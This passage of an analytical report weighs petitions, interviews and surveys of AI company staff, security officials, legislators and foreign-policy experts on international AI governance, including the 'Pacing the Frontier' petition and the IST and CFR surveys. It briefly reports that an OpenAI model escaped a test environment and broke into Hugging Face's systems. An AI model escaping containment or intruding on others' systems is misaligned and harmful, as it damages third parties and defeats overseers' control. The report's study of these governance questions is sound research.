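Most of what is known about AI company staff's views on international governance comes from a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, and one small set of interviews. General surveys of AI researchers are a poor substitute for asking company staff, and the 25 laboratory employees who answered Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey rated company practices, not arrangements between states.

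### Why company staff are hard to survey

A research team can build a list of AI researchers from conference papers, but many AI company staff never publish, and there is no public list of them. LinkedIn shows who claims to work where, but it mixes engineers with sales staff and doesn't check the claims. Emailing staff at work is risky for them because their employer may be able to see the message. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, which proposes its own staff survey, concludes that there is probably no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address.

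Employees caught criticising their company could lose their jobs. According to the same post, those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers at Chinese companies may attract government scrutiny.

Confidentiality is another obstacle, because an employee may be unable to explain a worry about an unreleased model without disclosing secrets. Until 2024, OpenAI also made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, according to The Information. OpenAI has dropped that policy, but staff elsewhere may reasonably wonder what their own contracts allow.

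Many employees also don't know, understand or trust their companies' internal channels for raising concerns, according to interviews with insiders reported in *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Employees who don't trust their employer to keep a concern confidential may well not trust a stranger to keep them anonymous.

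Staff also have money at stake, though it is hard to say which way this biases their answers. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares. But a scheme that held every company to the same pace might protect the leading companies from challengers, so staff who call for restraint aren't always arguing against their own interest. *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that some critics suspect *Pacing the Frontier* is an attempt to change the rules in the leaders' favour.

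### What the petition requests

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 with support from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI (Allwork.Space, *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort*, 2026). The previous week, an OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By 29 July the petition had 1,171 signatories.

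It argues that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. It says that society may therefore need time, but that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to deliberately slow all frontier AI development.

In one sentence, the signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

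The petition does not call for an immediate slowdown, a pause, a ban, a treaty, a new agency, inspections or a cap on computing power. It does not specify what danger would justify using the tools or who would decide. It also leaves open which countries would take part, so a US-China deal or a UN process would fit the wording equally well.

Some of the coverage misreported the request. A CNN story carried by the Los Angeles television station ABC7, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, described the request correctly.

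White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies in September to slow down, and that other major developers backed him. This call is easy to confuse with the July petition because Amodei had signed that too, but the petition's other signatories signed only the July text.

### Who signed

A copy of the list from the evening of 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 867 by name and 267 as "Anonymous" with an employer. The count kept rising for about a week. The programmer Simon Willison gives a total of 1,324, apparently from early August, and Fortune (2026) still put it at "more than 1,300" in September.

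| Employer | Signatories, 28 July | Share of total | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Endorsed the petition |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Endorsed the petition |
| Google | 191 | 17% | No official comment by 29 July |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Chief executive publicly opposed it |
| Others | 18 | 2% | – |

Nearly half of the signatories worked for Anthropic, so the total reflects that company more than the industry. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

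The petition was open to all employees, although Huxiu describes the signatories as AI researchers. The list includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer alongside the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Signing was hardly an act of defiance at Anthropic or OpenAI. Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after the launch that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. A junior employee at either company may even have felt some pressure to sign. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg argued on the day of the launch that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger. Sixty-two of his employees, including his chief scientist, signed anyway, and their signatures are probably better evidence of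 conviction than the same number from Anthropic.

Even with this much support from leadership, almost a quarter of signatories withheld their names from the public. Some may have feared their employer's reaction, and others may have feared abuse from strangers, but the withheld names suggest that many colleagues who agreed with the petition could have decided not to sign.

### What a signature records

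People can only sign a petition's fixed text or stay off the list, whereas survey respondents can usually disagree, choose a middle option or say "don't know". Petitioners also often want each signature to influence other people, an effect that survey teams try to prevent between respondents. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In an earlier letter on military uses of AI, staff similarly argued that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing the companies in negotiations worked only if "none of us know where the others stand", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

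People also draft petitions to attract signatures. In thezvi's judgement, this one was about as strong as it could be without losing important supporters, and the word "stop" would have driven many of them away. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity, complained that ordinary readers can take "address emerging risks" to mean hacking incidents, while signatories take it to mean human extinction. thezvi, who supports the petition, agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate.

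The comments that some signatories left show how much disagreement the text accommodates.

| Signatory | Employer | View |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Carroll | OpenAI | The world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban |
| David Clyde | OpenAI | Every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future is frightening |
| Francesca Surraco | Anthropic | Governments should impose binding regulation now |
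| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The current pace is not yet dangerous, but the option to slow down is important |
| Danny Sawyer | Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, so any attempt should be well prepared |
| Dylan Moore | OpenAI | The US should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors continue |

They also differ on international coordination. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the US and China would be enough to begin with. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, wants broad international consensus before anyone uses the tools. Schulman would like the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the US government.

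Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories commented, and people with strong or unusual views were probably more likely to do so. The comments are good evidence that signatories disagree, but they can't show how many hold each view.

It is even harder to know what non-signers think. Some oppose the petition, some don't care, some are afraid to sign, and some never heard about it. A few may consider it too weak. A petition doesn't distinguish between these groups, but a survey could with one extra question.

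### Dividing signatures by headcount

On the day of the launch, Andrew Trask used employee counts from LinkedIn to calculate the percentage of staff who had signed, and thezvi reproduces his figures.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 546 | 350 | 199 | 1,095 |
| Employees on LinkedIn | 5,567 | 10,473 | 10,219 | 26,259 |
| Signatures ÷ employees | 9.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

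Trask's numbers are unreliable because they come from searching the petition's web page for each company's name, which can count someone twice if the name also appears in their job title or comment. The Google figures are even less reliable because the signatures come from across the company, including the cloud business, but the headcount seems to cover only DeepMind. Google as a whole has well over 100,000 employees, which would bring its share below 0.2%.

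The main problem would remain even with better data. The table gives two invented versions of what all 5,000 employees of a company think about a petition that 500 of them signed.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 500 | 500 |
| Agree, but didn't hear about it in time | 1,000 | 200 |
| Agree, but won't sign a petition | 2,000 | 300 |
| Indifferent | 700 | 1,500 |
| Opposed | 800 | 2,500 |
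| Total who agree | 3,500 (70%) | 1,000 (20%) |

In both versions 10% of staff signed, but a large majority agrees with the petition in one, while half the company opposes it in the other. A 10% signature rate therefore doesn't mean that support is 10%, and it certainly doesn't mean that 90% disagree.

Support for the petition's own request is at least 10%, less anyone who signed to please the boss. Support for a stronger policy could be lower or higher than 10% with the same signatures. Suppose that 100 of the 500 signatories want AI slowed now and the other 400 want only the option. If no one else in the company wants a slowdown, support for one is 2%. If 1,000 non-signers also want one, perhaps including some who thought the petition too weak, support is 22%.

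Some signatories have said they want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". But these statements show only that at least a handful of people want one, not that all 1,171 do.

Differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff signed the petition at three times the rate of OpenAI's, although both companies endorsed it. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or more of them may have heard about the petition from a colleague on the first day.

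The petition is stronger evidence about senior staff, because readers can check which of them signed. Several people who direct research at the leading companies want the US government to prepare for a coordinated change of pace. Their support matters politically, whatever the other 95% of employees think.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews can reveal the reasons and reservations that a petition leaves out. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports anonymous interviews from August and September 2025, nearly a year before the petition. The interviews covered AI systems that help build the next AI systems, and how companies and governments should respond.

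The team invited 182 people and interviewed 25. It found seven through their publications and eight through workshops at machine learning conferences. The other ten came from professional contacts and participants' suggestions of colleagues who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier company (defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic) and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field and colleagues call the participants "leading researchers", although five were PhD students.

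Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This result is less striking because the team sought out people who already worked on the subject and recruited partly through the AI safety training programme that funded the study.

The participants were divided over "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Their doubts were mostly practical:

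- A precise limit, such as a test score, drifts away from the danger it is meant to represent, while a vague one such as "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure.
- Checking compliance would be difficult. One laboratory researcher called it "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement would take unjustifiable surveillance.
- A limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be useless.

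These objections apply to many of the treaties campaigners propose. They may also help explain the petition's broad appeal, because it contains no threshold for people to object to. In a comment on the petition, for instance, Song warns against "arbitrary thresholds".

Many of the sceptics preferred transparency. They suggested that companies should have to report their progress in automating AI research and reveal more about the models they use internally. The second suggestion responds to the worry that companies will keep models capable of AI research to themselves, which half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected. Only a fifth expected a public release.

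The level of support for transparency is less clear. The paper's abstract says that almost all participants favoured it, but the results section reports only five who clearly preferred it to fixed limits. Both could be true, since people can want transparency and fixed limits together. But the paper gives no number for "almost all", and the lead author did the main analysis alone, without a second person to check it.

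Researchers at frontier companies and in academia differed most in their expectations. Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research and said they regularly discussed it at work, with their leaders' encouragement. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student said people who raise such scenarios in academia risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

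Participants gave competing explanations for this, though they could all be true. Company researchers said they had watched confident predictions of failure turn out wrong. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and others noted that believers are more likely to join those companies. A survey of academics may therefore give a very misleading picture of how urgent company staff think the problem is.

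The paper does not report a similar divide over policy, and it could hardly have established one with only seven current laboratory staff. One person changing their mind would move that group's result by 14 percentage points.

The interviewers also had an optional question about an international treaty under which AI systems "should not be able to copy or improve themselves autonomously". Questions to laboratory staff rarely address international governance so directly, but Field and colleagues don't report how many people they asked or how many liked the idea.

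### Anonymous surveys of staff

No anonymous survey of AI company staff from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published results on international governance. The closest is a questionnaire that the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. It covers how staff raise concerns and how their companies handle risk. AIWI says it will use the results for internal strategy and research, and it doesn't seem to have published any. The Information reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when it campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

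The petition shows that many staff will identify themselves to an outside organisation they trust. Its organisers verified signatories' identities, according to Huxiu, and kept hundreds of names off the public list. A survey team could verify respondents' employers in a similar way, then collect their answers separately and without names. It would also have to persuade staff who did not sign the petition to take part, because nobody has yet recorded their views.

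## Policymakers and security officials: oversight at home and agreement abroad

National security officials can be as hard to survey as company staff. The Forecasting Research Institute had found them very difficult to reach before it worked on a 2026 survey of US practitioners, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). That survey, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, is the best available source on security officials' views on AI governance. Its published results cover domestic rules and arms control, but not a treaty or an international agency for frontier AI. Surveys of legislators and their staff cover international questions even less.

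### Who answered the security survey

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, for $150 each. Sixteen of them answered in an interview instead of online, which may have made them more careful about how they sounded.

Most respondents (87%) work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They include former under secretaries and retired generals. Of those with government experience, 47% had served in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President, 21% in the intelligence agencies and 17% in Congress. Fewer had worked at the Department of Energy (13%), the Department of Commerce (9%) or the FBI (6%). The published results don't separate serving officials from former ones, although only serving officials can act on their answers.

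All respondents answered the sections on general risks, warfare and policy, and could then choose to answer modules on their own fields. The cybersecurity and nuclear modules had 42 respondents each, and the module on chemical and biological weapons had 25, so one person accounts for at least 2.4 percentage points in any module result.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, funded the survey and was a partner in the project. It also published the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its campaigning could have influenced the choice of questions and who agreed to take part. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. About 93% of respondents had already worked on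 AI policy, risk or strategy, so the results describe security specialists with an interest in AI better than they describe the Pentagon or the State Department as a whole.

The survey also closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Tkeshelashvili has said she is sure this and similar incidents would have influenced the results.

### Oversight at home

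When asked to choose the most effective approach to cyber risks from AI, 93% of respondents in the cybersecurity module (39 of 42) favoured some regulatory standard: 36% chose federal minimum rules combined with sector-specific rules, 31% chose sector-specific standards, and 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes this as 93% support for "mandatory regulations". The full report uses the word "mandatory" only for the option that 26% chose. Many of the others probably also had binding rules in mind, but a sector standard can be voluntary.

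In the same module, 85% wanted oversight before AI systems reach certain capabilities. These appear to be the cyber skills covered by a neighbouring question, such as finding software vulnerabilities faster than human experts. But 92% thought existing AI agents could already do that. Most respondents apparently wanted oversight to come before something they believed had already happened, so the result is best read as a view that governance is late. The result has no chart and doesn't specify a form of oversight. About 40 people probably answered. The number can't be 42, because 35 of 42 is 83% and 36 of 42 is 86%.

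The whole sample was more divided on the balance between speed and safety. 38% wanted a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 10% would prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the combination closest to AGI, even though several leading companies are trying to build it. But wanting to prioritise something else is a much weaker position than wanting a ban.

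### The 61% who put the risk at or above their threshold

IST's headline finding is that 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for AI leadership. IST asked separately how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and how much catastrophic risk was acceptable in return for leadership in AI. Respondents answered both questions by choosing a range, such as 1% to under 5%.

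IST has not published the questionnaire with its report, so the exact wording of the threshold question is unclear. IST's descriptions of the question agree on its subject but differ in detail. In the main text, the question is how much risk would be tolerable in return for the "economic and strategic benefits" of leading in AI. In a chart caption, it is the probability at which pursuing leadership would be unacceptable. In the press release, it is the threshold for continuing to pursue US leadership.

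Of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their threshold, so they clearly thought it exceeded their limit. Another 39% put it in a lower range and 16% in the same range. How to interpret the 16% depends on the wording of the threshold question. If they named the highest risk they would accept, they may have considered the actual risk just about acceptable, but if they named the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable, they were rejecting it.

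Both figures also exclude half the sample, so the 61% is 34 people, or 31% of all respondents. Many of the excluded respondents had no threshold to compare with their estimate, since 24% of those asked said they were too uncertain to give one. Some of them may have found the risk tolerable, and others may have objected to trading any lives for leadership.

A risk estimate above an official's threshold also doesn't imply support for a particular policy. The estimate covered catastrophes caused by anyone's AI, including China's. If two officials gave the same answers and both judged the total risk unacceptable, one might want the US to stay ahead because falling behind would leave most of the danger in place, while the other might want a treaty.

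In the full report, the median estimate of the probability that AI will operate beyond human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The press release misreports this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen.

### Arms control, China and nuclear command

The table lists the survey's main published results on international agreements, China and nuclear command. None of its 58 numbered findings is about allies.

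| Subject | Answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the US should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons | 61% yes, 10% no, 17% uncertain; 14 people gave another answer | All |
| International coordination as a way to reduce catastrophic AI risks | 44% thought it effective, the lowest share for any approach | All |
| Lack of international norms for military AI | 66% concerned | All |
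| AI's effect on the risk of escalation between the US and China | 54% expected an increase, 7% a reduction; 27% uncertain | All |
| Uses of AI that should be off-limits | Deciding to use nuclear weapons (96%); autonomously controlling nuclear command systems (89%); starting military action that could escalate between states (70%) | All |
| Adding AI to nuclear command systems | 50% concerned, 29% neutral or mixed, 21% positive | Nuclear module |
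| An AI-driven arms race in nuclear command | 72% at least moderately concerned | Nuclear module |
| How arms control should address AI in nuclear systems | Confidence-building measures (72%); bans on specific uses (62%); AI to help verify treaties (59%); informal norms alone (26%); not at all (5%) | Nuclear module |

The 61% support for arms control is the best evidence here that security specialists want an international agreement of any kind. Most of the 14 people who gave another answer also offered conditional support. Some doubted that such an agreement could be designed or enforced, and others wanted non-binding norms first. But the question was about weapons, and a treaty on AI-enabled weapons could restrict autonomous drones while still letting companies train any model they liked.

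Many respondents evidently support arms control without expecting much from international coordination. Between 69% and 79% rated model testing and technical safeguards as effective against catastrophic risks, depending on the section of the IST report, compared with 44% for coordination. The sections differ by about five points, perhaps because one leaves out people who were unsure. One explanation for the lower rating of coordination is that the US can test models on its own, but coordination requires other governments to cooperate. It is also easy for a respondent to say that the US should pursue an agreement, even one that will probably fail.

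The result on norms for military AI needs more caution. More than a third of respondents gave this risk the highest rating, "extremely concerned", but according to the IST report nobody gave that rating to any other diplomatic risk. That would be very odd with more than 100 respondents, and a fault in the questionnaire or the data seems more likely. If so, norms may not have been the leading concern.

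Nearly all respondents supported human control of nuclear weapons, which mostly matches existing practice, since US policy already keeps launch decisions away from AI. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would put a similar rule into law, but left out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The survey's question about off-limits uses didn't specify whether a national policy, a statute or a treaty should enforce the limits.

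The nuclear module gives clearer evidence about international measures. The specialists could choose several answers, and most wanted confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about how each side uses AI in nuclear command. Only about a quarter favoured relying on informal norms alone. The percentages all fit a base of 39 people, so "72%" is probably 28 specialists. In their written comments, respondents agreed that nobody yet has robust ways to verify AI in nuclear command systems, but many thought AI's clearest benefit was in checking compliance with nuclear treaties.

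The 93% who favoured cyber regulation would not necessarily support a treaty. All three kinds of standard they chose from were American rules, which the US government could write and enforce by itself. Someone could want strict federal rules for exactly that reason and have no faith in a promise from China.

At the launch event, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, called for detailed official talks with China on biological, cyber and nuclear risks. This was the institute's recommendation, not a survey finding. Every respondent was based in the US, so the survey can't show whether Chinese officials would want such talks.

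### Local officials in the United States

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, researchers from several universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a nonprofit, drew random samples from its list of US officials and collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. These random samples are a much better basis for generalising than IST's professional networks, although the results still depend on who chose to answer.

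The two waves took place about six months before and six months after ChatGPT's release. The table shows how many officials agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government".

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Each wave surveyed different people, so the results can't show how many individuals changed their minds. The rise in overall support is statistically significant, but the apparently larger shift among Republicans is not. The results are three years old, and AI has become a more partisan subject since then.

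The survey also covered 15 specific policies, and each respondent rated five. Support was highest for stricter data privacy rules (80%), retraining for workers at risk from automation (76%) and regulation to make deployed AI safe, robust and fair (72%). All 15 were domestic policies. Semiconductor subsidies and immigration reform for AI developers were the closest to foreign policy.

Among the same officials, 56% expected AI to make war between great powers more likely and 49% expected more international conflict, though about a quarter answered "I don't know" to each question. The survey offered only national remedies, so it can't show whether officials who feared a war would have supported an international agreement to prevent one. Most respondents (54%) also said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI in their jobs, which suggests that many of their policy preferences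 were tentative.

### Legislators and their staff

Recent polling of congressional aides has mostly covered a domestic dispute over President Trump's effort to stop states from regulating AI separately. In a survey by CNCT Capitol Pulse, 57% of aides preferred a combination of federal and state rules and 37% preferred federal rules only, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. Support for the combination was almost identical among Republican and Democratic aides. Neither HillFaith's account of the survey nor the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) gives the number of aides who answered.

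Another article in the *HILL STAFF VIEWS* series reports that 86% of aides wanted government, not private industry, to regulate AI. That figure is the simple average of 77% for Republicans' aides and 96% for Democrats' aides, so it is correct only if the survey included about equal numbers of each. The question offered a choice between government and industry, with no option for an international body.

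YouGov surveyed 108 British members of parliament in 2023 for Appraise, an AI policy network. According to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023), only 6% believed that existing regulators had the skills to handle AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) adds that 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. The survey predates most of the current debate, and doubts about British regulators are not evidence that MPs want a global regulator.

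More recent evidence on British politicians comes from campaigns and Parliament. More than 125 UK lawmakers back a campaign by the pressure group ControlAI urging the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, according to Fortune (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK "and beyond". Bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one member called for "some kind of international agreement" and cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

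Unlike anonymous respondents, these politicians have taken public positions on international risks. But like *Pacing the Frontier*, these campaigns don't measure how many colleagues disagree. Lawmakers can also agree that superintelligence is a threat without agreeing that a treaty is the answer.

Diplomats would be especially useful to survey, because they would have to negotiate any agreement. IST's sample includes some (28% of respondents listed diplomacy as an area of expertise), but the results don't show their answers separately. European officials were part of Ojanen and colleagues' small, mixed panel.

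### Private views and government positions

Officials answer surveys as individuals but usually act on instructions. A diplomat who privately wants a binding treaty will still argue against one in Geneva if her government opposes it. Her survey answer may be sincere and still not predict how her country will vote.

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would have been a misleading guide to Pentagon policy on whether to put speed or safety first in AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which the paper quotes, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A few months later, only 29% of the survey's respondents leaned towards speed over safety. Many respondents had left government and others worked in different departments, so they weren't necessarily disagreeing with their own employer.

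Similarly, large majorities of both parties' congressional aides want government to regulate AI, yet Fortune (2026) reported in June that federal legislation had stalled. Aides don't vote on bills, and agreeing that government should regulate AI is much easier than agreeing on a bill. In an earlier Capitol Hill survey, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass*, only 13% of aides thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year.

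Party loyalty probably widens the gap between private views and votes. A reporter for NOTUS built a database of public statements and proposed bills from as many members of Congress as possible and found that they largely followed party lines, with most Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans favouring a hands-off approach. That seems at odds with the 77% of Republican aides who prefer government regulation to industry self-regulation, although the aides may have had very light regulation in mind. Public statements are the better guide to next month's vote because they already reflect the pressure members are under. Private answers may be more useful for predicting what would happen if party leaders changed their minds, since staff who already favour regulation would need little persuading.

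Politicians sometimes defy their party's leader. Fortune also reported that states were increasingly passing AI rules six months after Trump had warned them not to. In 2025, more than 260 state legislators signed a letter opposing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to StateScoop. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the letter. But state legislators have an interest in defending their own power to make law, and they have no comparable power over foreign policy.

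Officials' support is harder to turn into government action when that action is a treaty. In the United States, ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can always block it. The president can make some agreements without the Senate, but then the president's own view matters more than any surveyed official's. The 61% of security specialists who support arms control have no vote on ratification, though they could help draft an agreement and advise on how to verify it.

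Survey answers are better evidence where officials have discretion, for example over which AI systems to test first or which risks to include in a briefing. Even there, nobody has checked whether the officials surveyed acted as they answered. IST promised its respondents strict confidentiality, which probably made them more candid but also prevents outsiders from comparing their answers with what they later did.

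## Expectation: what foreign policy experts think will happen

People often mistake expectations for preferences, because predicting that a treaty will fail sounds like opposing it. The table shows four hypothetical people with different combinations of preferences and expectations.

| | Expects a binding AI treaty by 2035 | Doesn't expect one |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants one** | A negotiator who thinks an accident will force governments to act | A safety researcher who thinks the US and China distrust each other too much |
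| **Doesn't want one** | A Brazilian diplomat who thinks the US and China would write it to suit themselves | A US official who wants to keep the American lead and sees little risk of having to give it up |

If a researcher and an official make the same forecast about a treaty, a survey that collects only forecasts can't show that one supports the treaty and the other opposes it.

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, thinks the two countries will eventually need an agreement to stop either from fielding a dangerous AI model, but considers one "exceedingly unlikely" for now. McGuire set out this view in CFR's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published on the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. McGuire argues that countries have signed strategic arms control agreements either when they were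 at overall parity or after one had concluded that it couldn't win. Neither is true of AI, because US companies are six months to a year ahead and China still believes it can overtake them.

McGuire therefore wants the US to convince China that it can't catch up, and to negotiate from there. If a survey team asked whether the US should sign a deal this year, someone with this view might say no, and the team would count them with people who never want a deal. (The historical argument is weaker for AI than for missiles. A model that escapes its developer's control is a danger to the developer's own country too, so both sides might accept some limits without being equal.)

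### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

CFR ran its *AI and the Next Global Order* survey from 30 April to 16 June 2026. Nearly all the questions are about what the world will look like by 2035 and what might change that. None is about what respondents want. The closest is a ranking of four possible futures by how stable they would make the international order, but a respondent could rank a future as stable without liking it.

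The people CFR emailed included its corporate members. About 230 respondents described themselves:

- **Field:** 28% worked mainly in international relations or security, 17% in AI or computer science research, and 13% in government or a multilateral organisation.
- **Employer:** 33% were in the private sector outside AI, 22% in academia or research, 12% in national government, and 10% at AI laboratories or infrastructure companies.
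- **Age and place:** 41% were 65 or older, 1% were under 35, and 84% were based in North America.
- **Knowledge:** 73% rated their familiarity with international relations or global governance at 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 39% for technical developments in AI.

This group includes many business people, so "foreign policy experts" describes it only loosely. But forecasting a treaty probably takes more knowledge of diplomacy than of machine learning, so the group is fairly well suited to the question.

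Respondents used a slider to predict how coherent international AI governance would be by 2035. At least 356 people completed this part of the survey. The mean score was 32 out of 100 and the median was 29. More than 80% of respondents gave a score below 50, and 52% gave one below 30.

The questionnaire used a slider from 0 (fully coherent) to 100 (fully fragmented), but Brandt and Segal reverse the scale and report the results as coherence. Their published mean of 32 therefore corresponds to about 68 on the slider. Anyone who reads the published mean on the questionnaire's scale would wrongly conclude that the experts were optimistic.

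The meaning of a score of 29 is also unclear, because CFR described only the two ends of the scale. A respondent who expects today's mixture of EU law, voluntary codes and separate Chinese rules to continue might choose about 30. Another respondent might choose the same score but expect the major powers to sign a strict treaty on AI in nuclear command and disagree about everything else. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the respondent expects no treaty.

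Nobody will be able to score these forecasts properly in 2035 either, because no observable outcome corresponds to a forecast of 29. Even well-defined long-range forecasts take a long time to check. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, drew on research from 1988 and 1997 that they analysed only in 2022 and 2023.

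Respondents disagreed far more about who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. About 46% expected only two or three actors to have that ability, and 54% expected dozens. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected only two or three, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. The number matters for governance because two or three developers would be much easier to bring into an agreement than dozens. Yet most respondents expected fragmented rules, so many must have thought governments would fail to agree even with only a few developers to govern.

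### A treaty with verification

CFR also asked how likely it was that a multilateral treaty on frontier AI would be in force by 2035. To count, the treaty would need legally binding obligations and "a verification or enforcement mechanism beyond voluntary reporting", like the IAEA's safeguards. Respondents chose one of five answers, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

This is the survey's most relevant question for anyone proposing an international inspectorate. Brandt and Segal's written results give no figure for it, though they link to charts with some of the survey's other results. The 80% who expected low coherence is not a substitute for that figure, for the reason above.

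The question's criteria are also easier to meet than they sound, because neither the US nor China has to take part. A treaty with inspections between the EU, Britain and Japan would count, even if it covered none of the leading developers. A treaty between only the US and China would be excluded as bilateral, although it could cover most of the world's AI computing power.

Respondents then chose the actor most likely to have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. The options were the US and its close partners, the EU, a US-China agreement, a UN-led process, a coalition of states from the Global South, a private-sector initiative that states later adopted, and "other". A US-China agreement was the most common choice, but it received less than half of the answers. About 240 people reached this part of the survey.

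These respondents were choosing the most likely driver of a binding framework if one emerges, not predicting a US-China agreement. For example, a respondent might think that a framework has a 5% chance of emerging and that, if it does, there is a 60% chance that a US-China agreement will have driven it. She gives that route a 3% chance overall (0.05 × 0.6), but would choose the same answer as a colleague who considers a framework almost certain. Brandt and Segal's short summary of the survey calls a US-China agreement "a dim prospect", which is their judgement and not a survey result.

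The experts were also not saying who should lead. An expert might much prefer the UN, which gives smaller countries a voice, and still think that only Washington and Beijing have enough power to get a binding framework started. The result is therefore not evidence that specialists favour a bilateral deal over a UN process. Researchers would need to ask them a question like those in the choice studies to find out.

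### What the experts said about an accident

A conditional forecast is a judgement about what would follow if something else happened. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts the ordinary question of whether the Democrats will win the next election with the conditional question of how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Someone can answer the conditional question without any idea of who will win.

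CFR asked respondents to rate how much each of seven events would shift their estimates if it occurred within the next three years. More than 70% thought a serious AI-related accident or security incident with international repercussions would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% thought the same about a binding treaty.

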